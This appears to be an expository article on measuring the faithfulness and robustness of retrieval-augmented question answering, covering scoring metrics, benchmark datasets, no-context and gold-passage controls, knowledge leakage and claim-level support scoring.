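# Measuring the faithfulness and robustness of retrieval-augmented question answering on in-domain and out-of-domain benchmarks

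## What retrieval-augmented question answering is and what has to be measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model answers the question with those passages in its prompt. Language models hold a lot of factual knowledge in their trained weights, but its coverage is uneven and it is hard to inspect or update. A searchable collection of documents is easier to check and replace. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the technique under this name, and it has since become a standard approach to questions that need outside knowledge.

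Accuracy alone does not show whether a retrieval-augmented system used the passages it retrieved, because a correct answer can also come from the model's weights or from luck. Researchers therefore also measure faithfulness, which is how far the answer is based on the retrieved text, and robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up when the passages are irrelevant, missing or false.

### The pipeline, with one question

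*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a dataset that includes the question "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?" with the reference answer "singer-songwriter".

The system needs a corpus to search. Lewis and colleagues split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million non-overlapping chunks of 100 words, and *Retrieval is Cheap, Show Me the Code* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) still searches a 2018 copy. A retriever then ranks the chunks against the question. Older retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question. The neural retriever that Lewis and colleagues used turns the question into a vector with one network and each passage into a vector with another, then ranks a passage higher when the inner product of the two vectors is larger. The system keeps the best *k* passages. Shi and colleagues keep five by default, while *When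 Not to Trust Language Models* keeps one. Finally, a language model, called the generator, reads the question and the passages and writes an answer.

For the Shelley question, the neural retriever Contriever's top-ranked passage was about Michael J. Shelley, an applied mathematician who co-directs a laboratory at the Courant Institute. With that passage in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-3 davinci-003 answered that Michael Shelley is an American applied mathematician. Without a passage, it had answered that he is a singer-songwriter and musician.

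These two runs are samples of two probability distributions, and almost every measurement of a RAG system compares them in some way:

$$P_\theta(a \mid q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_\theta(a \mid q, D)$$

Here *q* is the question, *a* is a possible answer, *D* is the set of retrieved passages, and θ stands for the model's weights, which are the same on both sides. The notation follows *ClueAnchor* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trains models to pick out the key evidence in a set of passages. The left-hand distribution shows the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from its weights alone. The right-hand distribution depends on both the weights and the passages. No run shows the effect of the passages alone, so an evaluator has to infer it from the difference between runs.

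An average gain in accuracy can hide questions that the model gets wrong only when it uses retrieval. *When Not to Trust Language Models* sorted the PopQA questions by whether GPT-3 davinci-003 answered them correctly with and without a Contriever passage. The model was right both ways on 24% of questions, right only with the passage on 17%, right only without it on 10%, and wrong both ways on 49%. Retrieval therefore raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, with a 17-point gain partly offset by a 10-point loss. The losses came mostly from poor search results, as a reference answer appeared in only 14% of the passages where retrieval did harm, compared with 88% where it helped. The model could also answer well over half of the questions it got right with a passage without one.

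### Correct, supported and dependent

An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer. It is supported if the retrieved text states or implies it, whether or not the model used that text. It depends on the evidence if removing or altering the relevant passage changes it. Papers use "faithfulness" to mean either support or dependence, often without specifying which, although an answer can easily have one without the other.

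The table below shows the Shelley question in several situations. The answer "applied mathematician" is a real answer from GPT-3. The other rows are invented examples for models with different knowledge and habits.

| Passage in the prompt | Answer with the passage | Answer without it | Correct? | Supported? | Changes if the passage is removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography of the musician | singer-songwriter | actor | yes | yes | yes |
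| Biography of the musician | singer-songwriter | singer-songwriter | yes | yes | no |
| Biography of the mathematician | singer-songwriter | singer-songwriter | yes | no | no |
| Biography of the mathematician | applied mathematician | singer-songwriter | no | yes | yes |
| False biography calling the musician a dentist | dentist | singer-songwriter | no | yes | yes |
| Biography of the musician | actor | actor | no | no | no |

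If a model learned in training that Shelley is a singer-songwriter and the passage contains the same fact, its answer scores perfectly on accuracy and support but gives no evidence that the model used the passage. A model that ignores its passages entirely would score high on a test set full of such questions.

The dentist case is the reverse, because the model's answer is faithful to its passage in both senses but wrong. Following the passage is also what makes retrieval useful when the world has changed since training. Lewis and colleagues showed that they could update a system's knowledge by replacing its document index. When the passage contradicts what the model learned in training, which researchers call a knowledge conflict, a model that always follows the passage will be right about new facts and wrong about planted falsehoods. A faithfulness score cannot distinguish these cases,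 because they differ only in whether the passage is true.

GPT-3's actual mistake is milder than the dentist case. The passage was true but about another man, and the question gave no hint about which Shelley it meant. Someone who had never heard of the musician might call "applied mathematician" a fair answer, but it is scored as wrong because it doesn't match the reference answer.

An answer can also depend on a passage that does not support it. One PopQA question is what country Pierre is in, meaning the city in South Dakota. Without retrieval, GPT-3 answered "France". When Contriever retrieved a passage about an American basketball player named Jonas Farley Pierre, GPT-3 changed its answer to "the United States". This counts as a success for retrieval, although the passage does not mention the city.

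Systems often answer correctly without any visible support. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, so a missing answer string does not prove that support was missing. The rate also varies widely by dataset. When Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with ordinary retrieval, the model got 62% of TriviaQA questions right when no passage held the answer, but under 4% of PopQA questions, most likely because it had learned far more of the trivia than of PopQA's obscure facts.

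Removing a passage and altering it can lead to different conclusions about whether a model's answer depends on it. Suppose GPT-3 had received the musician's biography and answered "singer-songwriter". Removing the biography would not change the answer, because the model also gave that answer without a passage. Replacing it with the mathematician's biography would change the answer, as the real run shows. The model therefore uses the passage it is given, even though it can produce the original answer without one.

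### Scoring an answer

Correctness is measured by comparing strings, and three versions of this comparison are in common use. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) defined two of them, both of which ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match gives 1 if the answer is then identical to any of the reference answers and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as bags of words and combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

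$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

When a question has several reference answers, its F1 score is the highest F1 between the output and any one of them. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses containment accuracy, which is 1 if any reference answer appears anywhere in the output and 0 otherwise.

| Answer to the Shelley question | Exact match | Token F1 | Containment |
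|---|---|---|---|
| singer-songwriter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Shelley is a singer-songwriter and musician. | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Michael Shelley is a mathematician, not a singer-songwriter. | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

GPT-3 gave the wordy answer in the middle. Without the article it has six words, counting "singer-songwriter" as one, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1 and F1 is 2/7. (A script that splits the word at its hyphen would give an F1 of 4/9.) The last answer is made up and denies what the reference asserts, yet all three measures give it the same scores as the correct sentence above it. Exact match is too strict on wordy answers and containment is too lenient. F1 falls between them but is no better at telling a right sentence from a wrong one.

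People do not reach 100% on these measures either. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of others and got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. The mismatches were mostly over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". Reference answers can also be incomplete. PopQA lists only Robert Rodriguez as producer of the film *The Faculty*, so GPT-3 scored zero for naming Elizabeth Avellan, who produced it with him.

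Scores on different measures should not be compared directly, even when the datasets are the same. *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (Zhao, Yu and Xu, 2025) reports exact match on seven question-answering datasets, while *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 on the same seven. The definition of "accuracy" also needs checking. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* it means containment, which will rarely be lower than exact match on the same outputs and can be much higher if the model tends to answer in full sentences.

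### What the test questions ask

The same few datasets recur in this literature. Most RAG evaluations use only their questions and reference answers and let the retriever search Wikipedia, which suits some datasets better than others.

SQuAD is poorly suited to evaluating retrieval-augmented question answering. Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph they were shown, so some questions make sense only next to that paragraph. For example, one question about which Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty doesn't name the university. No retriever can reliably find the right paragraph from such a question, so a low SQuAD score is partly due to ambiguous questions.

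Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* from 95,000 question-answer pairs that trivia enthusiasts had already written, then independently gathered about six evidence documents per question. These questions make sense without a source document, but Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *HotpotQA* that most of them can be answered from a few neighbouring sentences in one paragraph.

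Yang and colleagues wanted multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more passages. They showed crowdworkers two Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for a question that required both. To answer one example, a reader must name the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" was released. The paragraph on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood. The answer, Malfunkshun, is in a paragraph about a different album that isn't mentioned in the question, so a single search using the question's words may well miss it. It is also harder to judge whether the passages support an answer, because neither paragraph is enough alone.

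| Dataset | What it asks | Where the questions come from |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | Factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine | Real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia |
| TriviaQA | Quiz questions on general knowledge | Trivia enthusiasts |
| SQuAD | Details of one Wikipedia paragraph | Crowdworkers with the paragraph in front of them |
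| HotpotQA | Questions that link or compare two Wikipedia paragraphs | Crowdworkers with both paragraphs in front of them |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi-hop questions, many about family relations or comparisons | Templates and logical rules over Wikidata (a database of facts) and Wikipedia |
| MuSiQue | Questions that need two to four linked steps | Single-step questions from older datasets, joined into chains |
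| PopQA | One fact about a person, place or work, often an obscure one | Wikidata facts in 16 hand-written templates, about 14,000 questions |
| WebQuestions | Simple facts, mostly about well-known people and places | Google's search suggestions, with crowdworkers' answers from the database Freebase |
| SearchQA | Clues from the television quiz *Jeopardy!* | An archive of the show, with search-engine snippets as context |
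| BeerQA | Questions that need anything from one step to several | SQuAD and HotpotQA, plus a small new set that needs three or more steps |
| Bamboogle | Two-step questions that a search engine fails to answer directly | The dataset's own authors, who wrote 125 by hand |

PopQA's templates explain the confusion over Michael Shelley. PopQA took a Wikidata entry linking a particular Michael Shelley to the occupation "singer-songwriter" and put only his name into the template "What is [subject]'s occupation?", so the question doesn't identify which Michael Shelley it is about.

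Chen and colleagues use all eleven of these datasets except Bamboogle. They train on questions from NQ, TriviaQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and use other questions from the same five as in-domain test sets. SearchQA, PopQA, BeerQA, WebQuestions and MuSiQue count as out of domain because the training data does not include them by name, but that label is doubtful for BeerQA, which draws on SQuAD and HotpotQA.

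## Running the no-retrieval and perfect-retrieval controls

A RAG system's accuracy is hard to interpret without two other scores for the same model, one with no passages and one with the right passages. Evaluators therefore need to run the model three times on the same questions. The first run gives the model only the question, and its score is the no-context accuracy, which many papers call closed-book accuracy. The second adds the passages that the retriever found. The third simulates a perfect retriever: it replaces these with the gold passages, which the dataset's annotators marked as containing the evidence for the correct answer.

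Suppose a system scores 60% with its own retriever. If the model scores 55% from the question alone and 65% with gold passages, retrieval has added five of a possible ten points. If the model scores 5% from the question alone and 95% with gold passages, nearly all of the 60% comes from retrieval, and a better retriever could add up to 35 more points.

The runs are comparable only if everything except the passages stays the same, including the model's settings, the questions and the scoring rule. To compare two generators, an evaluator must also fix the corpus, the retriever and the number of passages. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026), a framework that generates benchmarks from Wikipedia, gave every model the top five documents from one retriever. Its prompt also set the date to 29 September 2025, which matters because some questions contain phrases like "9 months ago". Raising the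 number of documents for two of the models made both right and wrong answers more common, because the models declined fewer questions.

The prompt can't be identical in every run, because an instruction to use the passages makes no sense when there are none. But its wording affects the score. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tried three wordings on Qwen2.5-3B with the same questions and retriever, and got exact-match scores of 9.0%, 12.0% and 12.5%. At a minimum, every prompt should give the model the same permission to decline. If the prompt allows "I don't know" only when there are no passages, the no-context score will be too low and retrieval will look better than it is.

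### What models can answer from the question alone

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, use the term knowledge leakage for benchmark questions that a model can answer without retrieval. They judge a benchmark by two quantities:

$$\text{leakage error} = \text{Acc}_{\text{no context}}$$

$$\text{answerability accuracy} = \text{Acc}_{\text{gold}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{no context}}$$

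Accuracy without retrieval should be low, and the gain from adding gold passages should be high, because that gain is the most a perfect retriever could add. The usual multi-hop datasets are poor by this standard. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly answered 50% of a HotpotQA sample and 75% of a sample from QASC, a multiple-choice science dataset, from the question alone. With gold passages it scored 84% and 93%, a gain of 34 points on HotpotQA and 18 on QASC.

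Liu and colleagues also argue that leakage gets worse over time as benchmark questions and answers enter training data, which they call benchmark ageing. Scores do rise from older models to newer ones. In *Hi-Q* (2026), which tests a method for refining search queries, GPT-4o-mini answered 13.1% of MuSiQue questions by exact match with no retrieval, and GPT-5 answered 25.0%. But stronger models have more general knowledge anyway, so the rise does not show that MuSiQue entered the training data. Scores also depend on the age of the facts. Do and colleagues found that GPT-5, whose training knowledge ends in September 2024, answered 48% of their questions when the evidence dated from 2024 and 30% when it dated from 2025.

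For newer models, no-context scores vary widely with the type of question. *ORQA* (2026) has 480 questions on professional knowledge. When the questions were open-ended, GPT-5.4 answered 54.2% correctly with no tools and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 53.1%. With web search, the frontier models reached about 71% to 73%. Models can answer far fewer questions about particular financial documents from memory. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and their accuracy dropped from 77.9% to 12.0% when the retriever did not supply sufficient context.

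Many benchmarks mix questions that models can answer without a source with questions that depend on one, and the proportion of each affects the overall score. The wine benchmark *OenoBench* (2026) separates them into groups of 1,601 and 1,665 questions, respectively. Every model configuration, including those with Claude Opus 4.7, scored 27 to 40 points higher on the first group.

The question-alone run also misses one way a model's own knowledge can help, which is by improving retrieval. Some systems have the model write follow-up searches. When GPT-5 did this in *Hi-Q*, its queries often included the linking names that a multi-hop question depends on, even though no retrieved passage had contained them. GPT-5's prior knowledge thus helped the retriever find the right passage. A question-alone run could score zero on such a question even though the full system relied on the model's memory.

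### Rebuilding questions around invented names

Liu and colleagues address this with SeedRG, which turns an existing benchmark question into a new one about things that do not exist. It first extracts a graph of the entities and relations in the question and its passages. A language model then proposes a replacement for each entity that is of the same type but unlikely to be familiar, such as one composer for another. SeedRG makes the same replacements in the question, the answer and the passages. For example, one HotpotQA question asks who has the lowest vocal range in the band Cosmos, and the answer is Jānis Strazdiņš. In the new version, the band is Aetherius and the answer is Raimonds Bērziņš.

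Each new item must then pass two checks. The first extracts the graph again and rejects the item if the graph's structure has changed. The second gives a model the new question three times without any passages and rejects the item if any response contains the correct answer. A rejected item goes back for different replacements.

| Model and input | HotpotQA, original | HotpotQA, rebuilt | QASC, original | QASC, rebuilt |
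|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, question alone | 50.0% | 1.4% | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5, gold passages | 83.8% | 43.2% | 93% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, question alone | 45.9% | 13.5% | 82% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, gold passages | 93.2% | 73.0% | 99% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, question alone | 31.1% | 4.1% | 77% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, gold passages | 81.1% | 51.4% | 98% | 92% |

Leakage nearly disappears. GPT-5's 1.4% on rebuilt HotpotQA is one question out of 74. QASC questions have eight options, so the 14% to 17% there is close to chance. The second check, which removes questions that a model can answer, explains some of this but is unlikely to explain all of it. Liu and colleagues generated the items with GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model than the three they tested.

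Simply asking a language model for new questions worked less well. Liu and colleagues explicitly told the model to write questions that required their passages, but GPT-5 still answered 19% of the HotpotQA-style questions and 32% of the QASC-style questions without them. One of the new questions was about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*.

### Why accuracy with gold passages fell as well

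GPT-5's accuracy with gold passages fell from 83.8% on the original HotpotQA questions to 43.2% on the rebuilt ones, which is a problem for SeedRG because it aims to keep the questions equally hard. Liu and colleagues' evidence on difficulty comes mostly from the graphs, whose size and density changed by less than 5%, but the text around a graph can stop making sense even when the graph's structure is preserved.

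The loss of memorized answers can explain only part of the drop in scores on the rebuilt questions. When GPT-5 misread a passage, it could fall back on what it knew for the original questions but not for the rebuilt ones. It answered half of the original questions without passages. Even if it got all of those right again with gold passages, the remaining 33.8 points of its score came from the other half, so it answered at least 68% of the questions it couldn't answer from memory. If the rebuilt questions were as easy to read, it should have scored around 68% on them. The same calculation gives 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 73%, and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 51%.

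This leaves 14 to 24 points unexplained. The calculation assumes that the questions a model can answer from memory are no harder to read than the rest. It also ignores partial memory. A model may know one of the two facts a question needs, or may read more accurately about familiar people.

Experiments with more careful rewriting suggest that familiarity helps less than that. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names, numbers and dates in the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles with invented ones, following rules such as keeping events in order. Across nine models, overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 5.3 points, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 going from 95.7% to 92.3%. The largest drop for any model on any question type was 15.7 points. Wrong answers to reasoning questions about the altered texts matched the real-world answer only 1% to 3% of the time, so the models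 were rarely just reciting what they remembered. Each question concerns a single document, though, and memory may help more when a model has to link two.

In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) did test linked facts. They kept MuSiQue's questions but rewrote the gold passages around invented facts, so a model had to set aside anything it remembered. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 59.1% to 50.9% and Qwen2.5-7B from 35.0% to 24.8%. Both models scored exactly 0% from the question alone, but this is weak evidence about what they remembered, because a model that recalled a question's real-world answer would be marked wrong.

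Flawed items are the other obvious possible explanation. A language model drafted the question-answer pairs for *MemoReason*, and people had to correct almost half of them. Tighidet and colleagues estimate the total human effort at around 200 hours. SeedRG used a weaker model and two automatic checks, neither of which would catch a passage that uses the old name in one sentence and the new name in the next. Questions about invented entities can still be readable. In *MemGym* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, replacing names and numbers and repairing the item checks lowered the score without evidence from 70–85% to 11%, while the score with all the evidence was 81%.

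Flawed items can't explain all of GPT-5's drop either, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 73% of the same rebuilt questions from the same gold passages. Barring a few lucky guesses, at most about a quarter of the items can be unanswerable. GPT-5 trailed Claude by 9 points on the original questions and by 30 on the rebuilt ones, so part of its drop must come from how it handled the rebuilt questions. It may have declined to answer more often when the names were unfamiliar. The drop most likely combines the loss of memorized answers, flawed items and GPT-5's handling of the rebuilt questions. Having people answer the rebuilt questions from the gold passages would show how many are sound.

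Liu and colleagues also claim that rebuilt questions reveal differences between retrieval systems that leakage had hidden. This holds for GPT-5 on HotpotQA, where four retrieval systems scored between 84% and 87% on the original questions and between 30% and 47% on the rebuilt ones. On their third dataset, which the paper calls WikiHop in some places and 2WikiMultihopQA in others, the gap between the best and worst systems instead shrank with all three models. With GPT-5, it fell from 19 points to 10.

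The gold run is not a strict upper limit. HippoRAG, which searches a graph of entities, scored 47.3% on rebuilt HotpotQA with GPT-5, compared with 43.2% for the gold passages. The difference is three questions out of 74 and could easily be due to chance.

### Separating known from unknown questions

An average over all questions can hide a loss on some of them, as the PopQA results for GPT-3 showed. Pandey looked for such losses in models small enough to run on cheap hardware, from 360 million to 8 billion parameters. The main experiment tested four of these models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each model first answered every question without passages. Pandey labeled the questions a model got right by exact match as "known" for that model and the rest as "unknown". The known questions made up 1.3% of the total for the 360-million-parameter model and 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B,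 the largest of the four.

Pandey then ran the same questions with passages from a neural retriever, and again with an "oracle" passage, which is any passage in the corpus that contains a reference answer. The bottom row of the table below weights the two groups by size.

| Qwen2.5-7B, exact match | No passages | Retrieved passages | Oracle passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown questions (81.5%) | 0% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
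| Known questions (18.5%) | 100% | 48.8% | 58.4% |
| All questions | 18.5% | 15.5% | 22.7% |

The net effect of retrieval is the gain on unknown questions minus the loss on known ones, each weighted by how common the group is:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = p_{\text{unknown}} \times \text{gain} - p_{\text{known}} \times \text{loss}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, the gain adds about 6.5 points (0.815 × 8.0) and the loss subtracts about 9.5 points (0.185 × 51.2), so retrieval lowers accuracy by about 3 points.

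This is the same 3-point fall as in the bottom row of the table, split into its two parts. The oracle passage gives a gain of 4.2 points. Pandey concludes that models of this size mostly fail at using passages, and that better retrieval would not help them much.

The conclusion depends on the oracle passage answering the question, and often it probably doesn't. Pandey's corpus contains a reference answer for 75.6% of the questions, but it is only about 2% of English Wikipedia, so it should include the relevant article for only a small share of them. Most of the matches must be incidental, such as a passage that mentions Denmark for some other reason when the question is which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. HotpotQA questions also usually need two passages, and the oracle supplies one.

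When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, the 3B model replied that it could not tell from the context. Pandey counts this as a failure because the passage contains the name Andrew Lloyd Webber. But if the passage named him only in connection with something else, the refusal was correct. Such refusals make up 24% of the 7B model's failures in the perfect-retrieval control.

Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% changed the results by at most one point. That check shows little if most of the passages are incidental. Small models do much better with properly annotated evidence. Yun and colleagues got 52% exact match from Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA and 35% on the harder MuSiQue, compared with Pandey's 22.7%. Pandey compressed the model's weights to four bits, which may explain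 some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The loss of 51 points on known questions is also too high, because Pandey sorted the questions using a single run. For example, a model that always knows 10 questions out of 100 and has an even chance on another 20 will get about 20 right on its first run, and these become the known questions. If it answers all 100 again, still without passages, it will get only about 15 of the known questions right, so it loses a quarter of them even though the task hasn't changed. It will also get about five of the "unknown" questions right the second time, so the gains and losses are exaggerated by the same number of questions and the net effect is sound. This can happen even if a model always gives the same output for the same prompt, because adding passages changes the prompt and can flip a borderline answer.

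An evaluator can avoid this by using one set of no-context runs to sort the questions and another to calculate the baseline. Exact match scoring also adds to the apparent loss if passages make the model's answers wordier.

These objections don't affect Pandey's overall finding, because it doesn't rely on the split. In a pilot with 200 questions, all four models did worse with retrieved passages than with none. Llama-3.1-8B's score also fell from 24.0% to 17.5% on 200 questions from Natural Questions with passages from the best of three retrievers. But in the main experiment, the top five passages contained an answer for only 16% of the questions, so these results mainly show how small models respond to irrelevant text.

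Splits like this also make it easy to mix up denominators. *RAG-Stress* (2026), which tests GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 among others, reports accuracy over all questions but measures the harm from misleading passages only on questions the model answered correctly without them. It warns readers not to subtract one figure from the other.

### Splitting by retrieval success as well

Do and colleagues add a second division, by whether the retriever succeeded. Their benchmark starts from Wikipedia sentences with citations. The pipeline checks that the cited page supports the sentence, turns the sentence into a small graph of entities and relations, hides one entity, and has a language model write a question whose answer is that entity. The cited pages serve as the gold documents. Annotators checked 200 questions and found 94.5% sound. Without retrieval, GPT-5 answered 39% of the single-step questions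 and Llama-4-Scout answered 8%. With retrieval, they scored 84% and 74%, so most of the difference between the two models came from what they had learned in training.

Retrieval counts as correct here if every gold document is among the top five. Together with the question-alone result, this gives four groups:

| Group | Right from the question alone? | All gold documents retrieved? | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
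|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | yes | yes | 96.9% | 97.4% | 93.7% |
| Resilience | yes | no | 87.9% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Augmentation | no | yes | 84.4% | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| Hopeless | no | no | 53.7% | 52.7% | 41.9% |

The augmentation row is the best single test of reading, because the model had failed these questions without retrieval and was then given the evidence. The three models score similarly on it. They differ more in the resilience row, where GPT-4.1 lost 31% of the answers it had gotten right without retrieval and GPT-5 lost 12%.

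The last row looks wrong because GPT-5 was right more than half the time, and a model that doesn't know the answer and hasn't received the evidence should rarely be right. Do and colleagues suggest that other documents in the corpus also contain the answer, or enough of it for the model to work it out. This explanation is very plausible, since only the pages that a Wikipedia editor happened to cite count as gold. It also casts doubt on the resilience row, because if many "failed" retrievals contained useful evidence, some of GPT-5's 87.9% came from reading good passages rather than resisting bad ones.

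*Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) deals with prior knowledge by reporting accuracy separately according to whether the model received the complete gold evidence. Like any score that depends on gold labels, this works only if the labels cover all the documents that hold the answer.

A four-way split can also leave very few questions in a group. A fifth of Do and colleagues' questions have a false premise, such as asking which formation in Peru contains a certain fossil when none does. GPT-4.1's resilience score on these is 100%, but it recognised only about two of the 200 false premises without retrieval, so the score is based on one or two questions.

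### Invented and unanswerable questions

Some benchmarks avoid leakage by using fictional material. For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote 54 questions in Japanese about fictional companies, people and products. Each question comes with documents that contain the evidence and others that only look relevant. They also made a second copy of each question with the evidence removed, where the right response is to say that the documents don't contain the answer. Six more questions with contradictory or cut-off evidence bring the total to 114. GPT-5 had the best overall score, at 87.2%.

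Removing the evidence tests for leakage and guessing, since a model that still answers must have got its answer from somewhere else. A model that always declined would get a perfect score on those questions, so Itai and colleagues also counted how often models declined when the evidence was present. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the questions that models should decline, with 95% in Japanese and 97% in English, but it also declined 26% of the answerable ones on average, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5. Each language had 54 answerable questions, so one question changes a score by almost two percentage points, and small differences between models mean little.

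In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated a larger set of unanswerable questions called CRUMQs. They collected recent news and scientific articles that cover the same topics as an existing corpus but are not in it. A language model then wrote questions that each combine two to six chunks of text, at least one from the outside articles, so the corpus alone should never be enough to answer them. They checked this by searching the corpus with each question and discarding the question if a language model judged that the top ten results could answer it. Using recent articles also makes it less likely that a model learned the answers in training.

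The same work measures a shortcut that a question-alone run can't detect, in which a model answers a multi-hop question from one passage. For instance, it can pick the only county mentioned when the question asks for a county. The test hides the connection between the passages and divides the resulting F1 score by the model's score under normal conditions. The ratio reached 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG, an older benchmark, where models scored almost as well when they could not combine evidence, but was at most 23.6% on CRUMQs.

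RAG systems built on GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro still correctly answered 12% to 19% of these questions, although the corpus was not supposed to contain enough information to answer any of them. On questions from an earlier method for generating unanswerable queries, the range was 26% to 39%.

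## Checking whether the retrieved text supports the answer

Support scoring counts how many of an answer's claims appear in the retrieved passages or follow from them. Comparing a model's accuracy with and without passages shows how much retrieval changes accuracy, but not whether the passages support a particular answer. Support scoring needs no reference answer, so it also works on questions from real users.

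### Counting supported claims

First, a language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own, replacing pronouns with names. A checker then compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported or unsupported. The score is the share of claims that the passages support:

$$\text{support}(a, D) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[D \text{ supports } c_m]$$

Here *c*₁ to *c*ₘ are the *M* claims in the answer *a*, *D* is the set of retrieved passages, and the bracket equals 1 if the passages support the claim and 0 if they don't.

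One question in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) asks how Caitlin Clark's debut in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, influenced attendance in 2024. A passage reports that attendance in Clark's rookie season was 2,353,735, up 48% on 2023 and the highest in 22 seasons. Suppose a model answers: "Caitlin Clark, who plays for the Indiana Fever, drove WNBA attendance up 48% in her rookie season, to 2,353,735."

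| Claim | Does the passage support it? |
|---|---|
| WNBA attendance rose 48% in Clark's rookie season | yes |
| Attendance that season was 2,353,735 | yes |
| Clark caused the rise | no, the passage gives only the timing |
| Clark plays for the Indiana Fever | no, although it is true |

The score is 2/4, or 0.5. The passage doesn't contain the claim about the Indiana Fever, though few readers would call it an error. The causal claim is harder to judge because it overstates something the passage does report. A lenient checker might accept it, which would raise the score to 0.75.

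The score also rises when the model adds supported claims. If it had added that attendance was the highest in 22 seasons, the answer would have scored 3/5 with the same two unsupported claims. An evaluator can avoid rewarding this padding by failing any answer that contains an unsupported claim, but that puts long answers at a disadvantage.

Longer answers can receive lower or higher support scores. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, had GPT-5.1 answer 50 questions from the same passages at three lengths. The average support score was 0.82 for answers of about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 0.64 for answers of about 249 tokens, presumably because the long answers went further beyond the passages. In another comparison, a prompt that encouraged longer answers raised the score from 0.61 to 0.77 on the same questions. That prompt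 also told the model to cite a passage for each claim and to say when the context was insufficient, and these instructions may matter more than length. Support scores are therefore comparable only between systems with the same answer prompt.

### Turning a one-phrase answer into a claim

Most answers in NQ and PopQA are a name, a date or a short phrase. An answer like "singer-songwriter" isn't true or false on its own, so the evaluator has to combine it with the question to get a claim that can be checked, such as "Michael Shelley's occupation is singer-songwriter." The simplest way is to put the text of the question in front of the answer, as *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) does. Each answer then counts as one claim. A yes-or-no checker scores each claim 0 or 1, and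 the score for a dataset is the share of answers that the passages support.

Checking the answer without first joining it to the question can be too lenient. GPT-3's answer to the question about Pierre, "the United States", might well pass by itself because the passage is about an American basketball player. The passage doesn't support the full claim that the city of Pierre is in the United States. Joining can't fix a vague question, though, and the mathematician's biography still supports the claim that Michael Shelley is an applied mathematician.

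A checker also has to compare a multi-hop answer with all of its supporting paragraphs together. If the evidence is split between two paragraphs, as in the HotpotQA question about Mother Love Bone, a checker that compares the claim with one passage at a time will mark the correct answer as unsupported.

### Entailment models and language-model judges

The method comes from research on summarisation, where evaluators wanted to know whether a summary contained anything its source did not. Early tools used entailment models, which are fairly small networks that estimate whether one text follows from another. SummaC (2022) ran such a model on pairs of source and summary sentences and combined the scores. FActScore (2023) split long texts into single facts and checked each one.

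RAGAS, which Es and colleagues released in 2023, brought this approach to RAG and used a language model for both the splitting and the checking. Its "faithfulness" metric, which is the formula above, is still in use. Levy and colleagues scored 122 pipeline configurations with it.

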